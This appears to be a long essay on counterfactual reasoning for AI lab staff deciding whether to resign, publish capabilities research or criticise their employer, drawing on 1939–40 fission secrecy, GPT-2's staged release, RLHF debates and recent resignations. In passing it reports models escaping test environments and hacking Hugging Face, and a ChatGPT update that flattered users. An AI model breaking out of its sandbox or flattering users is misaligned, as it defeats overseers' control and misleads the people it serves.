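The main argument is that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. Bengio thinks this work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals, and Bengio does not expect governments to regulate the companies in time, even though the companies ask for regulation.

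If safety work makes models easier to ship, the researcher in the worked example may have underestimated the acceleration. If it is 6 units instead of 3, the lab job is worth at most 4 units, so the outside job is better whatever the substitution rate. 80,000 Hours guesses that much research on making models do what people want still reduces risk overall, even if it also speeds up the field. It notes that people disagree sharply about which research reduces risk. A researcher who studies how to detect deception in a model probably has less reason to worry about acceleration than one who makes the model better at following customers' instructions.

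Bengio also offers an alternative in LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but Bengio says that it and similar groups are short of time and people. He is recruiting, so he has an interest in persuading lab staff to move. But if the shortage is real, a qualified person would be hard to replace at LawZero, and the outside job could be worth more than they had assumed.

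Both sides can accept the concession about resources. An interpretability researcher who needs access to a frontier model's internals might get little done at a nonprofit that has no such model, whereas someone who designs safety tests might lose much less by moving. Bengio doesn't explain how to distinguish these cases, and the general advice to leave suits the test designer much better than the interpretability researcher.

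If only those who care most about safety answer an appeal to leave, the labs keep their capabilities staff and lose their internal critics. The case for such an appeal is stronger when capabilities researchers respond. If s is 0.7, the engineer in the earlier example adds 1 unit of harm by staying and could do 5 units of good outside the lab.

One such researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026, aged 27, after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two. He told Booth that no single breakthrough had made him leave, but that progress was speeding up and was not under control. Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "definitely", though he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

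Before resigning, Coxon talked to many colleagues, who broadly agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks. He told Booth that they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, which in effect sets s at 1 for the race as a whole.

Fatalists may be right that one person can't slow the race alone. But if most people at a lab privately want it to slow down, and each stays quiet because the others seem to have accepted it, their silence helps keep the race going. In his resignation thread, Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". People can call for different conditions without resigning, so his question is a better argument against fatalism than against staying.

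Coxon's account comes from one person who had decided to leave, and he may have talked mostly to people who shared his worries. He also told Booth that many more people at OpenAI were there just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes. A call for change would presumably influence them less.

Benton gives a different reason for leaving: some useful work can only be done by outsiders. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and Benton doubts that anyone will find the political will to restrain AI while people outside the labs can't see what is happening at the frontier. He therefore chose to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. A company's own employees can run the same tests, but the public has less reason to trust their results. 80,000 Hours warns that evaluators and governments may also hesitate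 to hire former lab staff, especially those who still own shares in the company.

### What a departure can do beyond leaving a vacancy

If we consider only who would fill the vacant post, we can miss much of a departure's effect, including the signal it sends. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He was two months short of receiving them. People often dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, but that is harder to do when the person giving the warning has just given up a stake in the company.

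Suppose the researcher in the worked example faces an s of 0.3, so that staying is worth 5.5 units and the outside job 5. If resigning publicly has a one-in-20 chance of causing a change worth 20 units, it adds 1 unit to the value of leaving and reverses the decision. But such chances are easy to invent, and the researcher should also subtract the harm done if the resignation backfires and discount the benefit if somebody else would soon have resigned with the same message.

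Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributes the difference in 2026 more to the warning's reach and the political situation than to its argument. Anyone planning to resign therefore has reason to keep their estimate of the effect low, since their own post may not do as well as the most successful one.

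Coordinated exits can also have effects that no single departure has. Suppose a team of 20 has skills so rare that only five qualified outsiders are available. If one person leaves, the lab hires one of the five, and s is 1. If ten leave together, the lab can fill at most five of the posts, so s for the group is at most 0.5, even though each of the ten could truthfully have said they were replaceable. It could be lower still if the departures put off some of the outsiders, or if the ten included the people who would have trained their successors.

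Staff could promise to leave only if a certain number of colleagues make the same promise, so that, as with the ten developers, nobody has to go first. The threat might persuade the company to change before anyone leaves, and it would be most credible if the staff had other jobs waiting.

The third effect comes from what people do after they leave. Someone who leaves a safety team for another organisation takes most of their skills along, so the field may lose little. A capabilities researcher who moves to a rival lab may do the field no good, because their work does the same harm there. A resignation reduces capabilities work only if the person stops doing it, or if the move leads other people to do less.

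### What past departures changed

The clearest demonstration of employees' collective power came in November 2023, though it had little to do with safety. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Within days Altman was back in charge and most of the board had gone. OpenAI could have replaced any one of these employees, but not all of them at once. It also showed that staff can use this power to defeat a board that is trying to restrain a company's leader.

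Departures in 2024 led to a smaller but more definite change. OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or even reveal that the agreements existed. 80,000 Hours recounts that the company stopped the practice after it became known that May and caused a public outcry. This made it easier for later leavers to speak. The people who revealed the terms were hard to replace as sources, because only someone who had been asked to sign could describe them from experience.

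The superalignment departures had more mixed results. OpenAI lost the team, but one of its leaders, Jan Leike, moved to Anthropic to do what *Fortune* (2024) called basically the same job. *Fortune* saw the resignations as a sign that labs might have to compete for talent by showing a commitment to safety. Such competition would be a benefit of leaving, but it could also strengthen the lab with the best reputation and help it build more powerful models.

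Some people have left labs to build new organisations. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to work on more theoretical problems, for which he said the company "isn't the best" place (Fortune, 2023). He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. METR later investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Christiano's departure did not end his influence on OpenAI, which announced in September 2026 that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*).

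This is weaker evidence for taking skills outside the labs than it looks, because the founder was unusually able and most people who leave don't found anything. Somebody else might also have started a similar organisation, perhaps a year or two later. But a delay that long could have mattered a lot, because an independent evaluator can employ many people and examine several companies.

Other people who left founded competitors. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 and started Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. A TIME profile of Sutskever called it at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, that insiders had founded in the belief that they could build superintelligence more safely than their rivals. The profile added that the race had so far accelerated with each new entrant.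 ChatGPT's success and heavy investment would have accelerated it anyway, so the new companies aren't responsible for all of the increase. But a researcher who leaves to found a safer lab has to count how much the lab spurs its rivals as well as any good example it sets. In Anthropic's case, that means weighing its responsible scaling policy against the extra competition.

Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than any of these, with over 115 million views by the following day, according to Axios. Two people who had stayed at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders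 warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported.

Benton had left two weeks earlier and had been planning to explain his decision at some point, but he says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more at once. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. So one departure led others to speak, and some of the most useful statements came from people who had kept their jobs. Hubinger, for example, could describe the state of Anthropic's plans with an authority that Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, didn't have.

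It is harder to say how much of the wider reaction Coxon caused. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also attributes the surge of public attention to the chief executives of frontier companies, who called for a slowdown that same week. Concern had already been building, too. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems, and both had paused some evaluations (Fortune, 2026). More than a thousand employees had already signed the July statement.

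The work showed no immediate sign of slowing down. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If the publicity eventually helps to produce an agreement or a law, it could be worth far more than anything Coxon would have done by staying. Otherwise, the main direct effect of his leaving will be one vacancy in pretraining, which Anthropic can probably fill.

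## Deciding whether to publish capabilities work

Turning down a job leaves a vacancy that one other person can fill, but publishing a way to make models more powerful gives it to everybody at once, and the researcher can't take it back. The usual defence is that someone else would soon have found the method anyway.

The claim that someone else would publish the same result anyway justifies publishing only if three conditions hold. The replacement lag, which is the time until someone else publishes it, must be short, because secrecy could gain at most that much time. Publication must not draw in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. It must also help safety enough to be worth the time lost.

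A short lag before someone else would publish doesn't by itself justify publishing. Suppose each month a method is public does 2 units of harm by speeding up dangerous models and 1 unit of good by helping safety researchers. If another group would publish it in six months, publishing now does 12 units of harm and 6 of good. If they would publish it next month, publishing now does 2 units of harm and 1 of good. That is a smaller mistake, but still a mistake unless there is another reason to publish, such as a graduate student's need for a paper.

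It also matters whether the other group would publish. If a rival makes the same discovery but keeps it secret, nobody else can use it.

### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Physicists learned in early 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened from letters and interviews.

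On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on fission, to warn that he might later propose secrecy. In March the team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the same thing and reluctantly agreed to delay its paper. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

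At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until publication was clearly safe. Meanwhile, the physicists would share their manuscripts with cooperating laboratories. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Joliot replied that he preferred to publish. In an interview quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Weart paraphrases the Paris team's attitude as "Everybody is going to know it pretty soon anyway."

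On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it, and a British physicist warned the British government. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

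Joliot's argument therefore failed on followers and was doubtful on the lag. His team believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart, the only other group then doing a similar experiment was Fermi's, which was offering to keep quiet. If the only people likely to publish your result have promised not to, *s* may be close to zero.

Joliot had some excuse for not believing them. Szilard had promised a cable that didn't arrive for weeks, and Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. The French also had reason to think the news was out, because an American press service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the same neutrons in February. Two little-known refugees failed to persuade Joliot, but a leading American physicist might have succeeded.

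A year later, Szilard had more success getting a result about graphite withheld. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and Fermi kept it secret.

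German physicists measured the same quantity later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians, including Mark Walker, give the error less weight. Another German physicist had traced the problem to impurities in the graphite, and the army judged that purifying enough of it would cost too much. Even so, Fermi's figure might have persuaded the army that the expense was worthwhile.

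The German physicists were competent and looking for this result, and they still got it wrong. Someone who says that a rival will find something anyway is assuming that the rival will get it right. But the secrecy also hurt Germany's enemies, since British scientists who hadn't seen the figure thought carbon an unlikely choice too.

In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without realising that it mattered for bombs. Protests against the publication helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee had stopped American publication of sensitive papers, with no government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit by waiting. By then France was falling, which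 made everyone more willing to agree. But the committee also removed one of Joliot's worries, that he would stay silent while somebody else published first.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that it was withholding the trained model because people might use it maliciously. It released a much smaller version instead, then two larger ones in May and August.

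OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August, reports that the company had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. But nobody had publicly released a full-size version, and some groups had chosen to release their own models in stages.

But within days, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a model of the same size in *OpenGPT-2*. They wrote that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could reproduce many of OpenAI's results with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They justified the release partly by saying that their replication was not unique and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

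They were right that others could build the model. But several groups had built it without releasing it, so it didn't follow that somebody else was about to release it. Connor Leahy, who had made his own replica that summer, decided against releasing it. In *Addendum*, he wrote that even an imperfect copy might save somebody computing power in building a better one.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, more than two months after the Brown University team released theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says that the company kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. In the meantime, partners had studied how convincing the text was and found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone. It had seen no strong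 evidence of misuse.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 allowed some useful research but probably didn't prevent much harm, because the model wasn't yet good enough to do much. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said in 2024 that even if you're right about what will happen, you're unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, anyone could train a model of that class for around $20.

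The six months probably also understate how long full secrecy would have lasted, because OpenAI had published samples of the model's writing and a paper describing how it worked.

### Training on human feedback

Safety researchers have argued at length about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI, which later used it to make ChatGPT. In a 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF, he argued that this work had done little to speed up dangerous capabilities. He had wanted to get a simple method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising models whose work people can't easily check.

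Christiano thought companies could have got most of RLHF's commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by days. He also thought that holding such methods back would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so progress would be more abrupt when they noticed.

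Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also saw little sign that others would have developed RLHF soon. Anthropic was the only other lab with its own system, and he didn't count it because many of the same people had moved there.

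Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy for the public to use. People had not noticed how good language models were, and would have found out by GPT-4's release at the latest. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first appeared. Habryka was counting $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5% that Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano attributed much less to it.

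Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in early 2023. It was apparently trained without RLHF, though nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable, and he took this as evidence that imitation was not an adequate substitute for RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since some older models trained without RLHF didn't share its faults.

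Habryka also said that people had earlier defended RLHF by arguing that it might well not happen without them and would do little to make AI commercially successful, not that others would do it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, but that doing it early let researchers start sooner on what came next. On that view, both the benefit and the harm of his work came only from making things happen earlier. Christiano conceded that the head start had been worth less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3, so researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF. If so, the work may have brought the harm forward by only weeks, but it also brought little benefit.

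In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture criticised the wider argument, saying that what seems obvious to one researcher often isn't obvious to others. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason in steps before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became widely known, labs began training models to reason this way.

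Conjecture also argues that small gains early in a period of exponential growth have large effects later, which is only partly right. If a measure of capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5% makes every later level arrive about 26 days sooner, however early the gain comes. An early gain moves the dates further only if it also speeds up growth, for example by attracting investment. Habryka thinks ChatGPT did this, so the argument is stronger for a method that leads to a popular product than for one that saves a little computing power.

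Conjecture also objects that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would be large. It wants an overwhelming case for such work, because money and prestige already encourage people to find arguments for it. That standard would rule out a lot of useful research, perhaps including RLHF, but it is reasonable to ask for more than a plausible argument. Christiano's essay at least gives an estimate that others can dispute.

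### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups have each made the same discovery, and publishing it would be harmful. Each group decides independently, cares only about the common good, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes, which is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes the mistake.

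This supports the claim that someone will publish. If you are one of the ten groups and you hold back, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine publishes. Publishing raises the chance that someone publishes from 61% to 100%, so *s* is 0.61 and you add 39% of the harm. If all ten groups decided that secrecy was hopeless, all ten would publish.

The same numbers also imply that you may be the group that has made the mistake. Suppose you initially think publication is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and that any group judges correctly nine times out of ten. If you then judge it safe, the chance that it is harmful falls to 10%. But if you learn that another group studied the same result and decided against publishing, the chance returns to 50%. If two groups decided against it, the chance is 90%.

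This only works if the other groups had the result and withheld it because they thought it dangerous. A company's decision to protect a trade secret isn't evidence about safety. It can also be hard to know who has held back. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons and at first decided to tell nobody. Joliot could see that other people were interested in fission, but not that some, like Rotblat, were keeping quiet.

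Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share their reasoning if they safely can. If they can't, each should ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour. In one version of their model, a group acting alone should go ahead whenever it estimates a net benefit above zero. With four groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least as large as its typical error. A simpler rule is to publish only if you think most of the groups able to publish would vote for it.

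One objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly favour their rule. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the imagined vote could include the people affected. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for the chance that they are wrong largely avoid the problem.

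Ellsberg's example is little help to an AI researcher deciding whether to publish a capabilities result. He risked prison, so he had strong personal reasons to stay silent, and other people in his position probably leaked too little. A researcher, however, gets credit for publishing first and so has personal reasons to publish.

### What frontier labs publish now

Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and their competitors built on it. By 2025 Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), which cites a *Financial Times* report based on accounts from seven current and former staff. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that some papers faced a six-month embargo.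 One researcher told the *Financial Times* that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

Google DeepMind's motive for withholding research was mostly commercial. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work that made its own models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Safety researchers outside the company could have used such findings.

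Start-ups publish little as well. John Ioannidis examined 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Together, the 317 companies produced about 0.1% of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study understates how much these companies disclose because it didn't count blog posts or technical reports, where many now describe their work.

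Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, because they were worried about trade secrets.

A lab that withholds a paper can still use the method itself, so withholding it delays the lab's rivals but may not delay the lab at all. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that employees of both companies told Axios in November 2026 they feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

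This changes the argument for a university researcher. In 2017, if one group held back a good idea, another would probably have published it before long. Now a frontier lab may already have the idea and be keeping it secret. Publishing might then mainly speed up developers who are behind, who would otherwise have had to find the idea themselves or wait for it to leak. Whether that is bad depends on how careful those developers are, and on whether the leaders would speed up if their lead shrank.

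### Questions to answer before release

Publishing isn't all or nothing. Szilard's plan let physicists record their priority and share manuscripts privately, and OpenAI released the smaller versions of GPT-2 first. Waiting is also easier to correct than publishing, because a researcher who waits can still publish next month. Before releasing a capabilities result, a researcher should be able to answer these questions:

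- Which particular groups have this result or are close to it, and how long would each probably take?
- Would they publish it or keep it for their own models? If you offered to hold back, would they agree to do the same?
- Who would start working on this because of your paper, including people who would learn from the title alone that it can be done?
- Would it mostly help the leading labs, which may already have it, or the groups behind them?
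- What could safety researchers do with it before somebody else published, and could you share it with them privately instead?
- Is there a detail, such as a measurement, the code or the trained model, that you could leave out without losing most of the safety benefit?
- Has anybody who understands the result decided against publishing it, and was that because of the danger or for commercial reasons?
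- If you wait, what will you or anyone else do with the time, and when will you reconsider?

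## Deciding whether to criticise a lab in public

Lab employees who keep quiet about something that worries them often give one of three counterfactual reasons. They may think someone else will raise it. They may expect that if they speak, they will lose their access and someone less careful will replace them. Or they may believe that hurting a relatively careful lab would help a careless one.

The first reason weakens the last. If others will make the criticism anyway, the careful lab will suffer for it whether or not you speak. When s is 0.9, your silence spares the lab only a tenth of the damage.

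### "Others will say it"

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose n people know that a lab has skipped an important safety test. Each would gain v if the public found out, and only one person needs to speak up, but whoever does so loses c, for example through a damaged career. If c is less than v, anyone who knew that the others would stay silent would speak, but everyone would prefer that somebody else did it.

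If they can't agree on who should speak, each may leave it partly to chance. Let q be the probability that any one of them stays silent. Speaking is worth v − c. Staying silent is worth v unless the other n − 1 people also stay silent, so on average it is worth v × (1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, these are equal, so q^(n−1) = c/v. The chance that all n people stay silent is q^n, which works out as

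(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

If speaking costs a fifth of what each person would gain, the results are as follows.

| People who could speak | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

So more potential critics can mean more silence, because each of them relies more heavily on the others.

In this model, people who expect somebody else to speak are usually right. However many people there are, each has an 80% chance that at least one of the others will speak, so s is 0.8. Because there is a 20% chance that nobody else will, each person's expected benefit from speaking just equals what they would lose by it. But with ten people, the other nine would each gain as much as the speaker, so the expected benefit to the group is ten times the speaker's loss, even before counting the public. An employee who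 cares about everyone's safety should therefore speak at some values of s that would keep a selfish colleague silent.

The prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer may be wrong. When Jacob Goeree and colleagues had people play this game in an experiment, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but it was rarer for nobody to volunteer. However, the players chose independently. Employees at an AI lab have the same employer and similar contracts, so the same things may keep all of them silent.

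In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's secret exit agreements made departing staff promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Within about a week of the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares.

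Many people knew about these agreements, but anyone who waited for someone else to reveal them was mostly waiting for people who had signed the same terms. This made s much lower than one would expect from the number of potential sources.

That June, after those agreements had ended, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A confidentiality agreement forbids people from sharing information that might support a criticism, even when no non-disparagement agreement forbids the criticism itself.

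In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. If it does use them, people may reveal that they exist. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy internally, but this doesn't clearly cover someone who goes to a newspaper.

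Anthropic also relies on its employees to notice if the public versions of its risk reports leave out too much. It shares the full reports with many of them and says they will be in a position to object. That is a good safeguard, but it creates a volunteer's dilemma, because hundreds of people may notice the same misleading omission and each assume that someone else has complained. Anyone who does complain could tell their colleagues, so that others know whether they still need to.

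Diekmann's model also assumes that people listen to the first person who speaks. In practice, the public may ignore several warnings before it notices one. Suppose ten insiders each have a 5% chance of being heard. There is a 63% chance that the public ignores all of the first nine, so the tenth still adds about three percentage points to the chance that anyone is heard. For the tenth speaker, s is only 0.37.

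The effect of a public warning about AI seems to depend partly on when it is made. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril" but didn't explain exactly why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Coxon's resignation seven months later got far more attention. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had since dried out, partly because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, expected Coxon's warning to spread so far.

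People who follow AI closely may be especially bad at predicting this. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) admits that he thought little of Coxon's resignation at first, and blames knowing the subject too well. An employee who has heard colleagues discuss a danger for years can easily forget that most people have never heard of it.

Criticism based on specific knowledge is harder to replace than a general warning. David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted labs to have layers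 of protection against human error, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do, and thought new laws alone would not be enough.

Robinson also criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

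Coxon had already said that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly, so s for that general claim was close to 1. But very few people could have described from experience how the company prepared a dozen launches, so Robinson's account of a culture that leaves too little time for care was much harder to replace.

### "If I lose my access, someone less careful will take my place"

The argument for staying silent to keep your access is that someone worse would replace you. It works only if speaking out would probably end your access, you are using that access to do something valuable, and your successor would do less with it.

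Employees can overestimate the first of these risks. Hubinger and Marks both backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the world's approach to AI was incredibly reckless, and that saying so inside the company carried little social penalty. The researcher expected other labs to be less tolerant.

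Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI was worse. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI about as capable as humans at most work). He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 of mishandling sensitive information. Expressing an opinion therefore seems safer than sharing internal information, though a new recruit may have less freedom than a senior researcher like Hubinger.

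Losing a job may also do less damage than it seems. The safety researcher in the earlier worked example did 5.5 units of good at the lab when s was 0.3, and could have done 5 units elsewhere. If speaking out carries a 40% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is 40% of the half-unit difference, or 0.2 units. But for someone whose research requires a frontier model, and who could do only 1 unit of good elsewhere, the expected loss would be 1.8 units. Neither figure includes the harm to the researcher from losing a salary or a visa.

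Some safety researchers worry more about the effect on their colleagues. If one of them embarrasses the company, senior managers may come to see all safety staff as troublemakers and stop consulting them, which could do more harm than the critic losing their job. Others reply that a company that would sideline someone for calmly stating a common expert opinion would never have taken that person's advice. That seems too quick, because large companies are not that consistent, and a press officer might object to an interview that the executive in charge of releases would never hear about. One way to find out how a company would react is to say something mild in public first and see who objects.

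The case for working quietly is most convincing when quiet work has changed a particular decision. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled a new model because of safety problems found in testing, The News International reported. Only someone with access to the model could have found those problems before release. But AI risk was constantly in the news at the time, which may have made OpenAI more cautious. Nothing suggests that the testers would have achieved less if they had also spoken publicly.

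An earlier case favours public criticism, because testers who had access and were right didn't change the lab's decision. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. By the company's account, some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because other results looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained publicly.

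An employee who first raises a problem internally can decide in advance how long to wait before going further. Without a deadline, it is easy to keep waiting for the next meeting.

### "Criticism will help a more careless lab"

When Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) noted that departing researchers had mostly criticised OpenAI in public, and rarely Anthropic. Anthropic may have deserved less criticism, but some people may also have spared it because they preferred it to its rivals.

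Suppose a careful lab does 8 units of harm a year, and a rival serving the same customers would do 10. If criticism drives 5% of the careful lab's customers to the rival, total harm rises by 0.1 units. The criticism offsets this increase if it also leads the careful lab to cut its remaining harm by about 1.3%. If fewer than 80% of the departing customers go to the rival and the rest stop using AI, total harm falls even if the careful lab doesn't improve.

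The argument for silence is stronger if the rival is far more harmful than the careful lab. If the rival would do 40 units of harm, the same loss of customers adds 1.6 units, and the careful lab would have to become 21% less harmful to make up for it.

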